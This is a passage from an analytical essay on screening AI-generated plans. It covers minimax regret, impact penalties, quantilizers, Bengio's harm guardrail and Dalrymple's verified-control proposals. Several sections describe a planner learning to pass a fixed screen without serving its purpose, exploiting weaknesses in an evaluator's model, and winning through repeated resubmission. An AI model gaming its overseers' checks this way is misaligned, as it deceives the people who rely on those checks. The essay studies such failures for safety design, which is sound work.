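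One experiment uses a game with 64 levers, one of which gives a reward of 1 while the others give a penalty of 1. The agent can see which lever is right on some levels but not on others, and on the hidden levels the rewards and penalties are ten times larger. An agent that guesses on a hidden level expects to lose about 9.7, while a player who knew the right lever would gain 10. The agent's regret is therefore about 19.7, and practice cannot reduce it. On a visible level, regret can never exceed 2. Because the level generator favors high regret, it produces almost only hidden levels. An agent trained this way failed on visible levels, even though it could see the right lever.

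The remedy is to minimise the largest regret first, then set aside the levels where it occurs and minimise regret on the levels the agent can tell apart from them. An agent trained this way chose the right lever every time on the visible levels, and on the hidden ones it did no worse than an agent trained only on the first step. Beukman and colleagues found the same pattern with simulated robots that had to learn to walk while some levels included a guessing task they could not solve.

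| Walking score after training on | Lowest reward | Highest regret | Refined regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −49 | −50 | 257 |
| Cheetah | −16 | −19 | 321 |
| Hopper | 86 | 67 | 193 |
| Walker | 148 | 126 | 344 |

Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to contain regret that no agent can avoid, and they note that such regret has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. But the same weakness appears in the port example. Suppose a second version of the terminal earns 75 million in a boom instead of 100 million and matches the first in futures B and C. Both versions have a largest regret of 30 million, in future C, so minimax regret ranks them equally even though the second earns 25 million less in a boom. Evaluators who use minimax regret should break such ties by comparing the next-largest regret.

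In the most recent work in this line, *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) study how much regret comes from using a single strategy. They consider cases where the true environment becomes known shortly before the agent acts, as when a rescue team surveys the site first. Preparing a strategy for every possible environment may be impractical because each one needs training or approval, so their algorithm finds the best small set.

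With a single strategy, it matched or beat the existing methods on 11 of 13 test problems and fell short by 0.01 on the other two. On a small disaster-rescue problem, its largest regret was 0.34, compared with 0.57 for the three-step method from Rigter and colleagues. In a taxi game, its largest regret was 12.5, compared with 38.9 for the three-step method.

Adding a second strategy reduced regret more than any later addition. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, regret fell from 1.00 with the best single strategy to zero with a pair. It also fell from 5.92 to zero in a problem about managing a device's power, and it dropped substantially in the other four problems.

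The same is true in the port example. If the council prepares both to build the terminal and to keep the old port, and chooses once it knows how trade is developing, it has no regret in any of futures A to C, compared with a regret of 30 if it must commit to the terminal now. This works only if the council learns about trade before construction starts. In that case, a reviewer could approve an ambitious plan on condition that a fallback is ready.

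### Penalties for change and trusted sources of plans

Some designs limit how far an agent may depart from a reference point, without examining any list of futures. Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed one called attainable utility preservation. The designers choose some goals unrelated to the agent's task, and the agent pays a penalty for changing its own ability to pursue them. An action a is worth:

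R(a) − λ × average over goals i of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

R(a) is the ordinary reward, Qᵢ(a) is how well the agent could pursue goal i after the action, Qᵢ(nothing) is how well it could pursue it after waiting instead, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty for doing nothing is always zero, so the formula gives the status quo the same advantage that critics suspect robustness screening gives it.

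The vertical bars make the penalty the same for gains in ability as for losses. Turner and colleagues wanted this because an agent that becomes able to achieve almost anything may be hard to stop. Suppose a small action has a reward of 2 and changes the agent's abilities by 0.33 on average, while a large one has a reward of 8 and changes them by 3. With λ at 1, the actions score about 1.7 and 5, so the agent takes the large one. With λ at 3, they score 1 and −1, so the large action is worse than doing nothing, even if all its changes were improvements. Rescuing a quay that is about to collapse would also count as a change, because the penalty compares the rescue with letting the quay collapse.

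Turner and colleagues reported in 2020 that the method also worked in larger, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die by simple rules. The agent completed its task and avoided many side effects, with a modest loss in performance. A moderate λ can therefore allow useful work, but the right value depends on how the designers scale the rewards.

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is cautious because it chooses among plans from a trusted source, such as plans that experienced people would write. It ranks these plans by estimated value and picks one at random from the top share q, rather than searching for the best plan. If the source produces a plan with probability p, the quantilizer picks it with probability at most p/q. For example, if q is 1%, discarding the other 99% makes each remaining plan at most a hundred times likelier.

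This limits the damage from plans that exploit errors in the evaluator's model. In the earlier example, where ten of 1,000 plans dropped a safeguard, a quantilizer with q at 10% would choose a flawed plan at most 10% of the time. The same bound applies to brilliant plans. If people would write a transformative plan once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q at 1% selects it at most once in 10,000, however highly the evaluator scores it, and it never selects a plan that the source could not produce. Lowering q can raise those odds, but it also raises the odds of a disaster.

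### Blocking actions that might cause harm

A guardrail blocks individual actions without changing the agent's objective. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask how to bound the probability that an action causes harm when nobody knows which theory of the world is right. They consider a set of theories that all fit the evidence, one of which is correct. Following the majority could go wrong because the correct theory may be in the minority. Using the highest estimate of harm from any of the theories would be safe but would block many actions.

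Their compromise takes account of how plausible each theory is. Write w for a theory's weight and h for the probability of harm that it predicts. The guardrail finds the theory k for which w × h is largest and uses that theory's h as its bound. If t is the true theory and has gathered enough evidence to have the largest weight of all, then:

wₜhₜ ≤ wₖhₖ ≤ wₜhₖ

Dividing by wₜ shows that the true probability of harm is no higher than the bound.

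Suppose one theory has a weight of 0.9 and predicts a 1% chance of harm, and another has a weight of 0.1 and predicts 50%. The bound is the prediction of whichever theory has the larger product of weight and predicted harm. The products are 0.009 and 0.05, so the bound is 50%, although the weighted average is only about 6%. A guardrail with a threshold of 10% blocks the action. If further evidence cuts the second theory's weight to 0.01, the products become 0.0099 and 0.005, the bound falls to 1%, and the guardrail allows the action. If the second theory is in fact true, that action has a 50% chance of causing harm. The proof shows only that such mistakes stop once there is enough data, without establishing how much is enough. It also assumes that the observations are independent. For sequences of dependent observations, Bengio and colleagues derive bounds that hold only with a certain probability,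 and a higher probability generally means a looser bound.

This kind of guardrail is less strict with ambitious plans than a spread penalty, because it ignores how widely the benefits vary. It is strict with unfamiliar actions, because theories that agree about ordinary situations may disagree about new ones, and the bound then comes from the plausible theory that predicts the highest risk. Tightening the threshold can only remove actions from the permitted list. Suppose an agent can choose among actions with rewards of 10, 6 and 2, whose bounds on harm are 50%, 5% and 0.5%. The most it can earn is 10 with a threshold of 60%, 6 with a threshold of 10%, and 2 with a threshold of 1%.

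Like any screen, a guardrail can also preserve a dangerous status quo if it calculates its bound for new plans but not for the agent's default behaviour. In 2025 Bengio proposed building a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own, and that could supply other agents with estimates of harm.

### Small worlds and real plans

Some of these findings carry over to real plans because they rest on arithmetic. Assuming the worst separately at each stage is harsher than assuming the worst single future, and a pessimistic rule favors options with more evidence behind them.

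The sizes of these effects do not carry over to real planning. Mohammedalamen and colleagues' agents asked for help 89% of the time in a game where asking earned a quarter of the reward for a correct answer, and a different reward for asking would have changed that figure. In most of these tests, the researchers also wrote the complete list of futures, while a planning team has to guess which futures to include. The glider problem comes closest to practice because its twelve futures were hourly forecasts of real currents off Norway on 1 May 2020. It is also the problem in which the methods became hardest to tell apart on new futures.

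The most serious gap in these experiments is that they cannot measure how often a cautious objective would have rejected an invention that worked. The largest worlds in Lutz and colleagues' main comparison have 501 possible situations, and an agent never has more than eight actions to choose from. A bold strategy in such a world uses the same moves as a timid one, but takes a riskier route or places a larger bet. No agent could, for example, build a new kind of boat to cross the frozen lake.

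## Ways to screen AI-generated plans and keep the good ambitious ones

The agents in those experiments could choose only among moves that researchers had given them. An AI system that writes plans could propose the new kind of boat, and an evaluator would then have to decide whether anyone should build it. The evaluator could reject a plan that would have worked (a false rejection) or accept one that does serious harm (a false acceptance). The harm from each mistake changes when the planner can supply thousands of plans, redesign a rejected one within hours, and claim benefits that nobody can check.

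### What mistakes cost when plans are plentiful

Suppose a planner writes 1,000 plans, of which 20 are excellent, 10 are dangerous and the rest are ordinary. If the screen passes a fifth of the excellent plans and a tenth of the others, about 100 plans survive, including four excellent ones and one dangerous one. The screen has wrongly rejected 16 excellent plans, but a town that can build only one port loses little if it recognises one of the four that passed. If a human team produced one excellent plan in a decade, the same screen would have a four in five chance of rejecting it.

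Generating more plans also makes a stricter screen practical. If the planner writes 10,000 plans in the same proportions, the evaluator can use a screen that passes only 5% of the excellent plans and 0.1% of the dangerous ones. On average, ten excellent plans and 0.1 dangerous plans would pass, compared with ten dangerous plans under the old screen.

This works only if the screen's mistakes are scattered across plans. If every excellent plan depends on a deep-water quay, and the evaluator's model contains no ships that need one, the screen rejects all of them, however many the planner writes. This bias is also harder to notice when there are many plans, because many still pass the screen.

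Fast redesign makes a false rejection less harmful, because a planner that is told what went wrong can submit a better version the same day. But each new version is another chance for a false acceptance. If a dangerous plan has a 5% chance of passing the screen on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. To keep that overall chance at 5%, the evaluator would have to cut the chance per attempt to about 0.26%. An evaluator who allows resubmission should therefore count the attempts and make the test stricter as the number grows.

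When nobody can check a plan's claimed benefits, an evaluator who accepts it may get none of them, and one who rejects it never learns what it would have achieved. Ammann warns that society could lose in two ways from unchecked AI output, by failing to prevent security incidents and by not trusting useful applications enough to adopt them. One remedy is to make the planner supply evidence that is easier to check than to produce. In Dalrymple's 2024 thesis for the ARIA programme, an AI system searches for a proof that a plan stays within a risk limit. Another program, simple enough for people to verify by hand, then checks the proof. The proof is only as reliable as the model of the world it uses, and a plan's benefits often depend on how people will behave, which is hard to model.

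Drexler accepts that models may exchange messages people can't read while they develop and test proposals, but he wants the proposals themselves to be interpretable.

### A veto only for catastrophe

An evaluator could reject only plans that carry more than a small risk of catastrophic or irreversible harm, and rank the rest on expected value or regret. Suppose the port town would go bankrupt if it lost more than 40 million pounds. Over futures A to C, the status quo, the incremental plan and the terminal all pass, and the terminal ranks first on either measure. The free port could lose 100 million and the housing scheme 200 million, so the evaluator rejects both. If the evaluator removes them before calculating regret, they won't distort the comparison among the other plans.

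Vetoing a plan requires less of the evaluator than fully judging its merits. *Safety First* argues that safety requires only preventing actively harmful outcomes, which may be easier than ensuring good ones. *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023) reports Dalrymple's analogy that someone who knows nothing about music can still protect a listener's hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels.

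Harm is hard to define. Dalrymple wanted to express most limits as boundaries that an AI system must not cross, including the boundary between a person's body and the outside world. He acknowledged in an annex to Kolly and Segerie's essay that such a system could probably prevent deaths from violence or pandemics but not from cancer, because cancer develops inside the boundary. The rule itself would therefore wrongly reject a cure for cancer.

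In an example limit from Dalrymple's 2024 thesis, the probability that the AI system harms at least one person whom inaction would have left unharmed must be below 1 in 10,000. The limit applies to the whole plan, so the risk allowed per person shrinks as the plan reaches more people. If the risks are independent, each person may face a risk of about one in ten million under a plan that affects 1,000 people, but only about one in 600 billion under a national reform that affects 60 million. The reform also gets no credit for the injuries it prevents. Read literally, the formula would rule out almost any national vaccination programme, since even very safe vaccines cause serious reactions more often than it allows.

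Dalrymple offers the formula only as an illustration, and an evaluator could limit the total number of people harmed instead. His thesis adds a later step in which groups of stakeholders decide whether to go ahead, aiming to ensure that benefits exceed risks in expectation. Together, the two steps resemble a veto followed by a ranking on expected value. But a plan that fails the formal limit never reaches the stakeholders, so an overly strict limit can reject plans they would have approved.

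### Testing present policy like any other plan

If the evaluator adds future D, in which ships outgrow the old quay, the status quo loses 60 million and the incremental plan loses 50 million. Both losses exceed the 40 million limit, so the veto removes both plans and leaves only the terminal. An evaluator who exempted the status quo from the veto would have kept a plan that could bankrupt the town.

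A veto can also rule out every plan. If the terminal could lose 45 million, all three plans would fail, and the town would still have to do something. The evaluator needs a rule for that case, such as choosing the plan with the lowest chance of ruin. Without such a rule, officials will probably continue with present policy by default.

Including the status quo as a candidate plan is different from using it as the baseline for harm. Proponents of open agency designs have suggested more than one baseline. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis, like Ammann's, measures harm relative to doing nothing. In his 2022 architecture, Dalrymple suggested guaranteeing everyone at least their previous standard of living.

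A plan can pass against one of these baselines and fail against another. Suppose living standards would fall by 20% without action but by only 5% under the plan. The plan passes a comparison with inaction but fails a comparison with the past. If living standards would instead rise by 30% without action but by only 10% under the plan, it passes the comparison with the past but fails the comparison with inaction. Present policy can also fail the comparison with the past.

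Dalrymple also proposed that, for an initial period after deployment, reviewers should score only the effects of the AI system's own actions. Otherwise a system could fail the review because of harm already under way that it had not had time to prevent.

The planner has an incentive to predict that present policy will turn out badly. A separate team should therefore make that prediction and include the repairs and emergency measures that officials would take anyway.

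### Sending a plan back with the futures in which it failed

Robust Decision Making uses a plan's failures to revise it, and Dalrymple's 2024 thesis describes an automated equivalent. When a verifier finds conditions in which an AI controller breaks its specification, the training program adds those conditions to the controller's training data. Ammann's version of the programme extends this to proofs. Its tools should store the counterexamples from failed attempts and feed them into the AI's next round of search.

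Suppose the port council will not accept a loss of more than 5 million, and the evaluator sends the terminal back to the planner because it loses 30 million when trade stays flat. The planner adds a contract in which a shipping company guarantees a minimum yearly fee in return for paying less per ship during a boom. The payoffs change from 100, 20 and −30 million to 70, 14 and −4 million, so the terminal now passes. Its average payoff falls from 30 million to about 27 million, which is still five times that of the incremental plan.

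Sometimes the right response is to change the options. Bartholomew and Kwakkel explain that analysts who dislike the plans an optimiser finds go back and change the problem, including the actions the model allows. In their lake problem, that could mean adding a treatment plant. An AI planner could suggest such additions, but someone would have to add them to the evaluator's model before it could test them.

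A planner trained against a fixed screen may learn to pass it without serving its purpose. For example, the shipping contract protects the town only if the company can still pay when trade is flat. If the evaluator's model assumes that companies always honour contracts, a planner can pass the screen with a guarantee from a company that would go bankrupt if trade were flat.

Evaluators can make this harder by changing the futures between rounds. Bartholomew and Kwakkel describe a method from Eker and Kwakkel for finding new futures that lead to poor outcomes and differ from each other as much as possible.

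Feedback can also make plans less ambitious, because after enough rejections a planner may find that the easiest way to pass is to propose something close to the incremental plan. The evaluator can detect this by recording how much average gain each revision loses, which was about 3 million for the shipping contract.

### Building in stages

Another way to keep a large plan is to approve only its first part and state in advance what would justify the next. Planners who use Robust Decision Making often choose signposts, which are trends or events that would show that an assumption behind the plan is failing, and prepare a response to each. For policies that can cover part of a population, planners can use Manski's minimax-regret fraction as a guide to the size of the first stage.

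Dalrymple's 2024 thesis describes a strict form of this for automated control. Before every action, a verifier must establish that a backup controller could very likely still return the system to a safe state afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over. The backup only has to be verifiably safe, even if it performs poorly. The main controller can therefore use strategies that nobody fully understands, as long as each step passes the check. The evaluator no longer has to judge the whole plan in advance, which removes much of the reason for rejecting it.

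Time limits serve a similar purpose. In Kolly and Segerie's account, a high-level AI system might have authority for a week, while the narrow systems it directs might have it for a minute. A system's reward turns negative if it continues past its limit, and people can delete the high-level system and start again. Dalrymple's 2022 sketch considered a limit of some decades for the top-level system, to balance the danger of locking in its choices against the time researchers need to find a better approach. The limit strongly affects which plans are possible. A week may suit a power grid, but if a port takes five years to build, the evaluator would have to renew the system's authority more than 250 times.

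Staging can also lead evaluators to reject good plans. If only one shop in a hundred accepts a new payment system, few customers will bother with it, so a pilot could make an excellent system look useless. Piloting the terminal poses a similar problem because it is hard to divide. Stages that a plan describes as reversible may also be irreversible in practice. Once shipping companies have moved their routes and workers have moved house, closing the terminal does not restore the old port. The evaluator should check whether the town could still afford to stop at each stage, not just whether the plan contains a stopping point.

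### A reserve for long shots

Some plans will fail most robustness tests because they are unlikely to succeed. An evaluator can set aside a fixed share of the budget for these plans and judge them as a group. For example, a research agency with 100 million pounds could spend 10 million on 20 plans at 500,000 each. If each plan has a 5% chance of returning 20 million and otherwise returns nothing, the expected return is 20 million. The agency has a 36% chance of getting nothing back, but it would then lose only a tenth of its budget.

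The calculation assumes that the 5% is right, but that number may come only from the planner. If the agency funds the plans with the largest claimed returns, it rewards exaggeration. It could instead choose at random among the plans that pass the catastrophe veto, an approach that resembles Taylor's quantilizer. Random choice gives up some of the benefit of good estimates, so it makes most sense when the agency has little reason to trust the estimates.

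A self-copying program or an experiment with a modified virus may cost very little and still endanger millions of people, so the veto has to apply to the reserve as well. An evaluator also has to watch for large plans that a planner has split into pieces small enough to qualify for the reserve.

For plans that have no small version, the reserve can at most pay for studies or models that reduce the uncertainty, such as a survey of the seabed before the town decides on a terminal.

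### Checking what the screen rejected

Evaluators can discover false acceptances by seeing the results of the plans they accept, but they have to look for false rejections. One way is to have people review a random sample of rejected plans. In the example with 1,000 plans, the screen rejects about 900, including 16 excellent ones. A sample of 50 would contain about one excellent plan on average and would have a 40% chance of containing none. Finding none would therefore be weak evidence that the screen works well.

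Reviewers can improve their chances of finding excellent plans by sampling more heavily from rejected plans with high estimated value. If 12 of the 16 excellent plans are among the 100 rejected plans with the highest estimates, a random sample of 50 from that group would contain about six of them. The group will also contain many overestimated plans, and perhaps dangerous ones that exploit the evaluator's model, so reviewers need time to distinguish these from the excellent plans.

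The tools that Ammann describes could help because they would preserve failed attempts as well as successful ones and, when two changes conflict, identify the constraint at fault. If a planning system kept similar records, a reviewer could sort rejected plans by the rule that eliminated them. If a single rule caused most rejections of highly rated plans, the reviewer could check it first for the kind of consistent bias that an abundance of plans hides.

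Dalrymple's 2022 architecture includes AI services that search for outcomes people would strongly disapprove of even though they satisfy the stated limits. His sketch has no service that searches for the opposite error, outcomes people would welcome even though they break a limit. Adding one would be simple in principle, and it could find cases such as the cancer cure before anyone had to reject a real plan.

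Carrying out a few rejected plans at small scale, with money from the reserve, would provide better evidence of whether they work than human review. Reviewers cannot settle that question, and they may share the screen's bias against novelty. Researchers can also measure false rejections in simulation by giving the evaluator one model of the world and keeping a more detailed one for scoring. They would run every plan through both and count the plans that the evaluator rejected but that did well in the detailed model. That count would still depend on whether the detailed model predicted the results of unfamiliar plans correctly.

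### How cautious the evaluator should be

In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler argues that separating the roles and acting in small steps make failures less catastrophic. An evaluator who can stop a plan halfway can be more lenient than one who approves it only once, though Drexler does not draw that conclusion himself. He does not specify how cautious the evaluator should be or what baseline to use.

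Some of Drexler's critics think the arrangement is already too cautious. One commenter doubted that it could act quickly enough to stop a hostile AI system, or cheaply enough to compete with single agents. A defender replied that AI systems could do most of the checking, at perhaps 10 to 20 times the computing cost. Another critic questioned Drexler's assumption that such a system's goals would be easy to change, and suggested that people might want a civilisation's highest levels of decision-making to be conservative in their goals.

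Dalrymple's 2022 architecture judges a plan by its lowest expected value under any of a family of models, much like the maxmin rule in the carbon-budget study. A commenter summarising the idea explained that plans therefore don't have to survive every physically possible event, however unlikely, which no plan could do. The hope is that the family is wide enough to include some model under which a harmful plan fails, while useful plans still pass under every model. The commenter thought the proposal depends heavily on this balance, and noted that an AI system capable of finding such plans would also tend to exploit any weakness in the test.

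Dalrymple accepts that this caution means forgoing some benefits. He described his 2022 architecture as a compromise for a period of danger, and wrote that humanity would eventually need something more ambitious "on pain of astronomical waste". His 2024 thesis includes a simplified model of when rival developers would agree to use advanced AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. Under its assumptions, they could agree if it became safe to release superhuman agents within 15 years, and if the guaranteed systems delivered more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value in the meantime. The proposal could therefore succeed by its own criteria while giving up most of AI's potential value for more than a decade.

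Critics doubt it would achieve even that. Kolly and Segerie, who are sympathetic to the plan, warned that the major AI companies would have to stop building larger models for at least a year. A commenter on their essay found it implausible that anyone could build and run a provably safe robot factory this way, and thought a useful system would have to be able to do at least roughly that much.

Since then the programme has narrowed its initial focus to cybersecurity, and ARIA has moved £18 million from training AI models to building verification tools. Ammann points out that software with formal proofs of correctness has withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter, so strict checks can be compatible with useful products. Her thesis sets no target for how many worthwhile proposals a check may reject.

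The choice of applications also limits what we can learn from the programme about ambitious plans. Dalrymple's 2024 criteria favoured problems that scientists already understand in principle, whose behaviour is predictable, and for which existing methods provide a comparison. These conditions make the guarantees more credible and favour problems where an AI planner is likely to improve on existing practice, but they also make it less likely that the evaluator will face a plan unlike anything people have tried.
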